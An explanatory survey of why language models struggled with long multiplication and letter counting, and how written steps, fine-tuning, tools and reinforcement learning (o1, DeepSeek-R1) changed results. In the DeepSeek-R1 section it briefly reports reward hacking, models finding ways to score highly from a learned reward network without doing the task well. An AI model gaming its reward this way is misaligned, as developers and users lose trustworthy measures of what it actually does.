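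Qiu and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of reversing the answer's digits on a simpler task, multiplying a five-digit number by a one-digit number. Their small transformer reached 90.1% accuracy when it wrote the answer in the usual order and 99.3% when it started from the ones digit. They attribute the gain to the model's ability to use the digits it has already written to find the next one.

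In 47,134 × 9, the tens column holds 3 × 9 = 27. If the model has already written a 0 there, the incoming carry must have been 3, making the total 30 and the outgoing carry 3. The model can therefore find the outgoing carry from this column alone, without following the carries from the start. This shortcut works because the carry never exceeds 8 when one factor has a single digit. In a 4×4 product the carry can reach 35, and the written digit determines only its last digit. This may be why reversal without padding left Shen and colleagues' model at 28% on 4×4.

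Bai and colleagues' failing models also used single-digit tokens, wrote both factors and the product from the ones digit, and had factors of equal length, yet they stayed below 1%. The mix of training problems may explain the difference. Shen and colleagues' training set contained many short problems. A padded short problem is a long problem in which most of the single-digit products are zero, so the model could learn to combine the products a few at a time. Bai and colleagues trained only on four-digit factors, so their models had no easier cases to start from.

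None of this gave the models a method that works for numbers of any length. When Shen and colleagues tested addition, a model trained on numbers of up to ten digits dropped the extra digits of longer ones and wrote out only ten steps. They made its position signals less dependable, for example by inserting random spaces between the digits, so that it couldn't rely on finding a digit in a fixed place. They also had it repeat more of the problem at each step. These changes raised its limit only to 12 digits.

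### Writing the steps, then removing them

Writing out the steps breaks a long multiplication into pieces that a model can already handle. In *Faith and Fate*, prompts with worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on products of two three-digit numbers from 59% to 92%, but accuracy stayed near zero on the hardest problems. Training on the steps had a much larger effect. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, to write out the partial products (48 and 360 for 12 × 34) before the answer. The model then scored 100% on every size up to nine digits by nine digits.

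The written steps are long, though, taking 46 tokens for a 4×4 product and 246 for a 9×9 product. Deng and colleagues wanted the accuracy without the text, so they started with the model that wrote its steps and kept training it while deleting those steps from the training examples, earliest first. They removed a fixed number of tokens with each pass through the training data, eight in the 7×7 runs, until the examples held only the question and the answer. They call the result implicit chain of thought, because the model does the intermediate work in its internal state instead of in text.

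The deletions had to be gradual. Deleting tokens twice as fast gave worse results on 7×7 products, as did deleting them from the end of the working. Each deletion also changed the training target abruptly, so the researchers reset the optimizer, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. For the same reason, they removed slightly more than scheduled in about 2% of cases, which prepared the model for the next stage.

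The table compares the methods by percent correct. GPT-4 had five solved examples in its prompt, and the other models were trained on the task.

| Model and method | 4×4 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, answer only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small, written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Small, steps removed gradually | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| MathGLM-2B, answer only | 95 | 90 | not tested | not tested |
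| GPT-4, answer only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, written steps | 77 | 44 | 3 | 0 |

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced an earlier method, which trained an extra network to imitate the internal states of a model that writes out its steps. With this method, GPT-2 Small reached 97% accuracy at multiplying two 4-digit numbers but only 10% with two 5-digit numbers.

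These results count against the stronger reading of *Faith and Fate*. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, and GPT-2 Small trained on 808,000 of them, so it can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of the test problems before. *Faith and Fate* also argued that the chance of a wrong answer approaches certainty as problems grow, because errors accumulate across steps. That is true if the error rate per step stays fixed, but training on the steps evidently pushed GPT-2 Small's rate low enough for the 81 single-digit multiplications in the product of two nine-digit numbers.

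Dziri's finding about unfamiliar lengths still stands, since Deng and colleagues trained and tested on factors of the same size. Model capacity also limits the method. GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all the steps internally for 11×11-digit products, but with some still written out, it got more than 70% right at four times the speed of writing out every step. The method helped less with word problems. Mistral 7B got 51% on GSM8K without writing out its steps, compared with 38% when trained on answers alone and 68% with its steps written out.

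Bai and colleagues compared a two-layer model that had learned 4×4 multiplication by this method, with 100% accuracy, to the one that had failed. Attention heads let a token gather information from other tokens. In the successful model, each first-layer head looked at one pair of digits and stored the information needed for their product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer then collected the products needed for the current answer digit. To write the hundreds digit, for instance, the model needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the carry. It had stored the first product at the position of b₀ and the other two at the position of b₂.

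The researchers also used a simple linear formula to estimate the running sum, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, from each model's internal state, and the estimates were much more accurate for the successful model. Two layers are therefore enough for 4×4 products, but ordinary training had failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

### Training on the running sum

To test whether the missing running sum explained the failure of ordinary training, Bai and colleagues attached a small linear predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output the correct running sum at each of the eight answer digits. They added the squared error of those predictions, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the usual error on the answer. The examples contained no written steps. The two-layer model reached 99% accuracy on 4×4-digit products. It learned the ones, tens and leading digits first, as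 in the failed run, but then learned the remaining digits from the outside in.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this fix works only for multiplication, because someone has to know which hidden quantity matters and supply its value. They hope for a more general version but did not test one.

Developers can generate as many multiplication problems as they like and mark every answer exactly, which is normally what they want when they target a weakness. In the ordinary format, however, even 90 million examples were not enough. When the model got a middle digit wrong, the training signal did not identify which of a dozen products it had left out. Small models became much more accurate when training included the intermediate steps, either as text that was later removed or as an extra quantity to predict. Shen and colleagues' results are a partial exception because their model never saw a written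 step, but their format put short and long problems in the same layout and had the model write the digits in the order in which a person would calculate them.

### A 321-parameter multiplier

Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes that multiplication is inherently hard for neural networks. Wei argues that the middle digits of the product seem to depend on many distant inputs only because researchers write the problem as a line of digits and require the model to answer in a fixed number of layers. When long multiplication is done on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

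Wei wrote the factors in binary and arranged the products of their digits, aᵢbⱼ, in a grid, where each cell holds 1 if both digits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A network with 321 parameters updates every cell from its immediate neighbours, and a program applies this update repeatedly. The values move diagonally to the edge of the grid, where they add up, and carries pass from one edge cell to the next until nothing changes. Wei trained the network on numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits), with no errors on the 50 random pairs tested at the longest lengths.

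The result supports the claim that the procedure itself is simple, but it offers much less guidance on language models. The network starts with every single-digit product already in the grid. During training, it saw the correct next state of the grid at every step, which exposes the intermediate steps even more fully than written working does. The network does nothing except multiply, and it takes about as many rounds as the numbers have binary digits, whereas a language model that answers at once has a fixed number of layers.

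The grid alone wasn't enough for other kinds of network. Wei trained five of them on it in the same way, including two transformers. All five learned to predict the next step perfectly, but errors dominated their results when the program applied the step repeatedly to larger grids. The transformer for which Wei gives a size had 6,625 parameters, so the comparison can't rule out that a much larger one would succeed. Wei attributes the difficulty to the combination of task, layout and network, which leaves open how a general language model could come to use such a layout by itself.

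### Calculators and code

Developers can also avoid the problem by having ordinary software do the multiplication. In program-aided language models (PAL), a method published in late 2022, the model writes its solution to a word problem as a short Python program, and a Python interpreter computes the result. OpenAI brought the same idea to ChatGPT in 2023 with Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 write and run Python during a conversation.

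Python multiplies whole numbers of any length exactly, so longer factors are harder for a model using it only because the model has more digits to copy correctly. Bai and colleagues note that recent proprietary models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using tools.

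## Letter counting and other failures linked to tokens, 2023 to 2024

Language models also failed at a task that involves no carries and no products. In 2024 people began asking chatbots how many r's there are in "strawberry", and the usual wrong answer was two. Barolo points to a thread about the miscount on OpenAI's own forum. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, took the example from posts that year by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Anyone could check the answer in seconds, and the web article *The “Strawberry R Counting” Problem in LLMs* (2025) calls the question a viral meme. OpenAI's o1 apparently went by the name "strawberry" inside the company before its release, according to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*

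*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* reports that GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 words. Xu and Ma asked models to count a randomly chosen letter in each of 500 random English words. GPT-4o got 82.4% right, and eight open-weight models got between 27.2% and 60.8%. DeepSeek V2 scored lowest, but it solved 70.6% of the GSM8K math word problems, which most people would find harder than counting letters. Xu and Ma saw similar errors in six other European languages.

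### How counts add up across tokens

GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which contain one, zero and two r's, for a total of three. The blogger Spicker first published the split as "straw" and "berry" and later corrected it. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives another common split, "st", "raw" and "berry", which contain zero, one and two r's. The total doesn't depend on where the tokenizer cuts, because every letter falls in exactly one token.

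Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, states this as a general proposition. Suppose that a text consists of the tokens z₁ to zₙ joined end to end, and write #ₐ(z) for the number of times the letter a occurs in z. Then

#ₐ(z₁z₂…zₙ) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

A tokenizer's vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store how many times each letter appears in each token, then count a letter in a text by adding the numbers for its tokens. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, which with 26 letters makes about 5.2 million counts, most of them zero. These counts don't interact the way digits do in multiplication, so a model that had stored them would not need to write out steps.

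Boman's argument shows that tokens keep the information a model needs, but it includes no experiments, and a trained model may not hold such a table or may not use it. Training text seldom states which letters a token contains, but models learn some of this anyway. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) describe 2022 work showing that models trained on tokens can recover correct spellings. One explanation is that the tokenizer splits related strings in different ways, so the model is trained on the same letters in different tokens.

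### Whether models know the letters

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) used 19 synthetic tasks to isolate reasoning about letters and track when models acquired it. The skill appeared suddenly and only late in training. They explain this with percolation models, which describe how scattered links join into one connected network once there are enough of them. On this view, learning which letters make up a token is much like learning commonsense facts, which are also learned one at a time. They attribute the delay to tokens, and a small change to the models' design considerably improved reasoning about letters.

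If the skill comes late, a small model may not have learned the letters. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a different explanation in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answer was one, two or three equally often, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

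The models did about that well. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers evenly over the three numbers. Instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests, reached only about 40%.

Datta and colleagues then looked for the correct count inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the count from a model's internal state at one layer, and tested it on words that were not in its training set. At the last token of the word, the probe was right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for words that the model went on to miscount. The probe did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's accuracy there stayed below 80%.

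Datta and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer into a prediction, as if the network ended there, to see where the answer went wrong. The wrong answer gained most in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by about 7% in the Llama model of the same size. They conclude that the models encode the count but that late components suppress it in favour of the habitual answer.

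The probe results fit Boman's proposition well, since single tokens gave the clearest signal, above 90% in the early layers. They show that a classifier can extract the count, but not that the model had worked it out and was about to use it. The evidence for suppression comes from about 100 prompts that the models got wrong, and in any such prompt the wrong answer has to overtake the right one at some point. The late timing is informative, but Datta and colleagues did not test whether intervening on the late layers would make the models count correctly. They also caution that larger systems may behave differently.

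### Whether the split matters

If tokens hide the letters, some ways of splitting text into tokens should cause more errors than others. Uzan and Pinter built CharBench to check this. They sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a public text collection and wrote questions about them that a one-line program can mark. Seven models had to reply with only a number, so the scores measure answers given without written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

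| Model | Count one letter | Count distinct letters | Position of first occurrence | Position of last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.45 | 65.51 | 64.65 | 63.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.54 | 47.32 | 42.89 | 27.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.11 | 52.08 | 28.96 | 20.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.52 | 57.31 | 57.85 | 38.72 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.21 | 44.83 | 54.24 | 41.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.90 | 43.07 | 34.11 | 20.74 |
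| Mistral-7B | 71.65 | 30.63 | 20.76 | 15.89 |
| Average | 77.34 | 47.96 | 43.64 | 32.37 |

The strawberry question was the easiest of the four kinds. Across the seven models, a right answer correlated most strongly with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31 on average), followed by the length of the word (−0.21) and the number of tokens (−0.05). For GPT-4o, accuracy was unrelated to the number of tokens. There was almost no overlap in the words that different models missed.

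Even the strongest of these correlations, −0.31, accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between right and wrong answers. Part of this correlation may come from guessing. The models tended to undercount, and a model that leans towards "1" when unsure will do worse on letters that occur two or three times. The same habit would raise a model's score on CharBench if most of the letters asked about occur once, as is likely in short strings. This may explain why Mistral-7B reached 71.65% there while the similar-sized models in Datta and colleagues' balanced test stayed near chance. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* did find, by Boman's account, that errors rose with the number of tokens as well as with length and repeated letters.

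Every model in CharBench reads tokens, so the benchmark's correlations compare one token split with another and can't show how the same model would do if it read letters. Adding more strings wouldn't change this.

Xu and Ma tried to supply a word's letters directly by putting dashes, spaces or commas between them. In a separate test, they overrode the tokenizer so that each letter became its own token. Accuracy stayed the same or fell, and they concluded that tokens were not the cause of the errors.

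Xu and Ma also rejected two other popular explanations. The first was that models had seen too little text at the level of letters. They split film reviews and Twitter messages into separate characters and asked models to classify the tone as positive or negative, or to identify the emotion. Accuracy dropped only slightly, so they inferred that the models could reason about letters. The second explanation came from a 2024 theoretical result that linked counting ability to the size of a model's internal vectors and predicted more errors on words with many different letters. Xu and Ma tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on sets of 500 words, holding either the length or the number of distinct letters fixed. The number of distinct letters made no clear difference, but accuracy fell once words reached ten letters.

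A later study weakens the evidence from the first two tests. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed three models multiple-choice questions one character at a time. Gemma 2 9B lost only 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points of accuracy because it internally rebuilt almost all of the tokens it would normally have received. When the researchers removed the rebuilt tokens from the early layers, accuracy dropped sharply.

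A model can therefore judge a spelled-out film review by first putting the words back together, without reasoning about letters. It may do the same with a spelled-out "strawberry", which would explain why separating the letters did not help Xu and Ma's models to count. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues did not test counting. Uzan and Pinter object more simply that extra dashes and spaces produce text unlike anything the model trained on.

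The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. CharBench is evidence against the idea that awkward token splits determine which words models get wrong. It does not settle whether reading tokens makes models slower to learn letters, as Cosma and colleagues found, and *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) still names tokenization as a key factor. Xu and Ma's best-supported claim is that the failure was not inevitable, because they also found ways to remove it.

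### Positions, reversed words and decimals

Finding a letter's position requires more than a stored count. To locate the last r in "strawberry", counting from zero, a model needs the lengths of "str" (3) and "aw" (2) and the number of letters before the last r in "berry" (3), which add up to 8. The way a word is split into tokens does matter for this task. For GPT-4o, the property most closely related to errors was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of about −0.25. Models appear to have more trouble with the order of letters in a long token than with which letters it contains.

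Writing a word backwards also depends on the order of its letters, and the model must then produce a string it has rarely or never seen. GPT-3 almost always failed to turn reversed words back into the originals.

In January 2025, the technology journalist Kyle Orland asked several models for a short paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spelled "CODE". Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025) repeated the test on other models. DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o all spelled the word with the first letters and presented them as the second. OpenAI's o1 pro succeeded after four minutes and ten seconds.

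Chatbots in 2024 also claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, an error Karpathy listed among his examples of "jagged intelligence". Tokenization may be the cause, since GPT-4's tokenizer gives "11" a single token and the model may compare 11 with 9 as whole numbers. Another possible cause is that software versions and section headings, both common in training text, put 9.11 after 9.9. A model that read every digit separately would still need to distinguish decimals from version or section numbers. Writing 9.9 as 9.90 avoids the problem under either explanation, much as padding with zeros helped with multiplication, so its success would not reveal the cause.

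### What developers did about counting

The most reliable remedy was to have the model write out its reasoning. Xu and Ma compared asking for only the number with several prompts that asked for steps. With steps, GPT-4o scored close to 100% on all four of their tasks, which covered letter counting, word length, distinct letters and whether one string occurs inside another. A majority vote over several attempts gave the most consistent gains across models, but adding more attempts did not clearly help further. The words were random, so the improvement did not depend on the models having seen the questions before. Rewording the question did not help, whether Xu and Ma wrote the new version themselves or used one improved by Claude.

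Spelling a word out puts each letter into the text separately, but a model can still miscount them. In an example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, a model spelled S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly, wrote that it saw one R, and then gave a total of two.

Anthropic addressed counting errors in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. In the prompt it published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic told the model to think step by step when asked to count words, letters or characters, and to number each one before answering. This instruction applies to any word, but it does not improve the model's ability to count in a single pass, without writing out the steps.

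Writing code is an equally general solution. Xu and Ma found that models specialised in programming solved the counting tasks when asked for a Python program but failed when left to choose how to answer, even though they could write the code. Extra training on mathematics brought no obvious improvement.

Fine-tuning can change the answer a model gives in a single pass. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on 7,790 words, each paired with its number of r's, testing it on 7,790 others, and repeating the experiment for the letters a and m. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on the test words.

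| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

The skill transferred almost completely to new words but unevenly to other letters. Training on r nearly eliminated errors on m but left errors on a unchanged. The team suggests that the model learns how many r's each token has, which explains the transfer to new words but not the improvement on m. That improvement makes more sense if GPT-4o already had some information about the m's in each token and fine-tuning taught it to use that information, in line with Datta and colleagues' findings. The lack of improvement on a has no obvious explanation.

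Smaller models gained less, and got worse at some other tasks. When Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on letter-counting examples with worked reasoning, its accuracy on new words rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting distinct letters fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, and at finding a word's length from 74.6% to 64.4%. It also lost a point or two on general tests such as MMLU. Adding solved examples to the prompt similarly helped the open models count a given letter, but made most of them worse at counting distinct letters.

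*StringLLM* (2024) reports broader gains from fine-tuning three open models on string processing. Accuracy on random strings rose from 14–22% to 67–74%, while average scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points. But the models answered these questions by writing programs, so they may have learned to write better code rather than to identify letters more accurately.

A developer can also train a model on just the famous question about the number of r's in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents signs that companies did so with recent models. In November 2025, leading chatbots answered the plain question correctly, but Gemini answered incorrectly when the word was misspelled with an extra r and a parenthesis was added.

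Karpathy showed how to teach a small model letter counting as a general skill. In October 2025 he released nanochat, an open kit for training a simple chatbot. Willison (2025) lists the data for its last stage of fine-tuning, 21,400 examples of science questions, word problems and conversation, with no set devoted to spelling. Karpathy then added a spelling set and published a guide to it. A script picks a word and a letter, phrases the question in one of many ways and writes a model answer. The answer spells the word letter by letter, keeps a running count, and then checks the total with a line of Python. A second exercise asks only for the spelling. Karpathy considers this the hard part, because the model has to learn the letters behind every token. His notes on the code say that small models need many extra examples to learn this, though larger ones eventually learn it on their own.

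## Late 2024 to early 2025: reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Karpathy's spelling exercises and the written partial products on which Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 both teach by imitation, training the model to reproduce worked answers token by token. This is harder with competition problems, because somebody has to supply a good solution to each one. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, instead relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct attempts. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored about 65 percentage points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reinforcement learning alone raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's base model by about 62 points.

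### What imitation leaves out

Published solutions rarely include a mistake and its correction, so a model trained only on them gets little practice at correcting its own errors. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a newsletter article from the week after o1's release, illustrates this with a neural network that learned a racing game by watching a person play. The player almost never left the middle of the track, so the network had no examples of how to return there, and its small errors grew until it drove off the track.

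Imitation also treats harmless differences like serious ones. If the training text has "2+2=4", then "Two and two make four" counts as a mismatch, just as "2+2=5" does. Reinforcement learning scores the whole attempt by its result, so the model can phrase the steps in any way that leads to the right answer.

Reinforcement learning gives no useful feedback to a model that never reaches a right answer. Imitation gives feedback on every token, so developers still use it for the early stages of training.

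### One training step

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's own procedure in detail. Each step starts with 32 problems. The current model writes 16 attempts at each, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program then checks all 512 attempts. For mathematics, it looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and compares it with the known answer. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and for keeping its reasoning between the required markers, but the program does not check the reasoning itself.

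The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against the others at the same problem. If r₁ to r₁₆ are the rewards, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a correct attempt 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If all 16 attempts earn the reward for format, it has no effect, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount.

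| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success therefore counts for much more than a common one. If all 16 attempts are wrong, or all are right, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem at that step, so the method needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

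The update then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the problems:

J = mean of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the adjusted model would write attempt i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. Raising J makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clip function holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a correct attempt more than 1 + ε times as likely does not raise J further. The penalty D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets its weight. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

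DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first model of this kind, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Guo and colleagues scored the attempts with fixed rules instead of a second neural network because, in their experience, models in long training runs find ways to get high scores from such a network without doing the task well, a problem known as reward hacking. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit, although it still rewards a right answer that came from bad reasoning.

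### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the voting column gives the result of a majority vote over 64 attempts.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | MATH, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 60.3 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 85.5 |
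| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 94.8 |

o1 reached 93% on the AIME, or 13.9 of 15 questions, when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts. OpenAI said this score would place it among the top 500 students in the United States. The widely reported figures came from voting across 64 attempts. UW News (2024), for example, reported that the earlier model had scored 13% and o1 had raised this to 83%, without mentioning the 64 attempts. Voting exaggerates how good o1 was at a single try, but it hardly changes the size of the improvement, which is about 65 points with one attempt and 70 with the vote.

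OpenAI attributes the gain to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches the model to better use its chain of thought, the written steps that had already raised scores in 2022. It reports that accuracy rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time to think on each question. OpenAI does not say which problems it used or how it checked the answers. Understanding AI argues that the company concentrated on mathematics and programming because software can check the answers and can often generate new problems with an answer key. As evidence, the article notes that o1 was not noticeably better than its rivals at reasoning about language.

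According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1's gain over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, came from an added stage of reasoning training and did not require much more training compute.

### DeepSeek-R1 and learning without worked solutions

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained. The researchers skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers because they suspected that imitating people would narrow the range of methods the model tried. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Voting over 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

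The model's answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, none of which the researchers had asked for. During training it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Both accuracy and length jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, so the earlier limit had probably been restricting the model's performance.

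R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages, alternating fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. The table shows how the scores changed, in percent. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Model | Stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 95.9 | 46.6 |
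| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 95.9 | 72.0 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with general instructions added | 79.8 | 97.3 | 83.3 |

The extra stages added two points on the AIME and 37 on following instructions, so reinforcement learning alone could produce nearly all of the gain in mathematics. Imitation also helped considerably, as Dev1 reached 59% after training on a few thousand examples. It scored lower than R1-Zero, which the researchers attributed to the small number of examples, and more reinforcement learning closed most of the gap.

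R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can become strong at contest problems without being shown worked solutions after pretraining, but it doesn't show that worked solutions are unnecessary. Guo and colleagues state that the pretraining data contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. This material gave the model plausible approaches to try, and reinforcement learning then selected the ones that worked. The starting score of 15.6% fits this account, because a model that never solved a problem would have had no successes to reinforce.

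Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. The cost of R1's reinforcement learning fits that conclusion. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate of about $1 million, roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining the base model. Guo and colleagues expect the method to struggle on tasks such as writing, where no reliable verifier exists.

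### Multiplication and letter counting

Yuntian Deng, whose team had taught GPT-2 to multiply without written steps, tested o1 on long multiplication soon after its release. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), he reported that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers and o1 with numbers beyond nine digits. He gave no percentages in the interview, so both limits are approximate.

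Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit multiplications, compared with 16 for two four-digit numbers. Suppose that these were the only source of error and that each went wrong independently. A model that made errors in about 4.2% of the small multiplications would then get half of its four-digit products right, but it would need an error rate of about 0.85% to do as well on nine digits. Moving the limit from four digits to nine would therefore take roughly a fivefold drop in errors per step. That large improvement would still leave a limit, because a 20-digit product takes 400 such multiplications.

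Deng interprets the remaining failure differently. He told the University of Waterloo that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten digits, whereas a language model trained on up to nine digits typically cannot. Dziri's fine-tuned GPT-3 failed on sizes outside its training data, which supports Deng's claim about language models. The test cannot show whether o1 failed because the lengths were unfamiliar or because small errors accumulated, since OpenAI has not disclosed which multiplication problems, if any, it used in training.

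The limit also depends on how the question is worded. A reader commenting under Understanding AI's article asked for the schoolbook method with every carry written out, and found that o1 could usually multiply five-digit numbers but not six-digit ones. GPT-4o managed two digits and sometimes three. The blogger Niall Dalton later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with numbers of different lengths and different thinking budgets. Accuracy dropped abruptly as the numbers got longer, and a larger thinking budget moved the drop to longer numbers without changing its shape much. Harder tasks show the same pattern. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared reasoning models such as o1 with conventional models on calendar planning, navigation and other problems, and found that their advantage shrank as the problems became more complex. Using more tokens did not always raise accuracy.

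The evidence that o1 improved at counting letters is much thinner and mostly indirect. OpenAI's announcement includes no score for it. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* describes o1-preview decoding a letter cipher, which requires working with individual letters, and Understanding AI found that o1 correctly ranked 9.9 above 9.11, but both are single examples. Xu and Ma had already brought GPT-4o close to 100% on letter counting by asking it to write out its steps. Because o1 does this by default, a user who typed in the strawberry question would have got the same behaviour without a careful prompt.

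Models still made mistakes. For example, o1 miscounted the a's in a long string, and R1 failed to spell "CODE" with second letters. Present evidence suggests that reinforcement learning made reasoning about letters more dependable, but nobody measured by how much at the time.

### Whether the gains were real

The headline results came from the companies that built the models, which tested them on the February 2024 AIME. Its questions and answers had been online for months before o1 and R1 came out, so contamination of the training data could have inflated the scores. Developers could also have inflated them indirectly, by choosing between versions of a model according to their AIME results.

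Tests on new material suggest that the improvement was real. The journalist behind Understanding AI used a script to generate long stories about people moving marbles between coloured jars, then asked how many marbles each jar held at the end. Each story was new, so no model could have memorised the answer. GPT-4o could track about 50 moves but made errors by 70, while o1-preview and o1-mini could track up to 200. Davis (2024) gave o1-preview 105 original science and mathematics problems that he and Scott Aaronson had used on GPT-4 in 2023. It did significantly better than GPT-4 but was still well short of perfect, and it often failed on spatial reasoning.

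*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) provided the most systematic check for competition mathematics. The researchers run models on new contests, usually within hours of the problems' release and at most within a few days, which is too soon for the problems to have entered anyone's training data. Each model attempts every question four times, and its score is the average, with no voting. A program extracts the final answer and tests whether it is mathematically equivalent to the correct one. A language model also judges the answer, and the researchers inspect any disagreements. The public leaderboard marks models released after a contest, because their developers could have trained on its problems.

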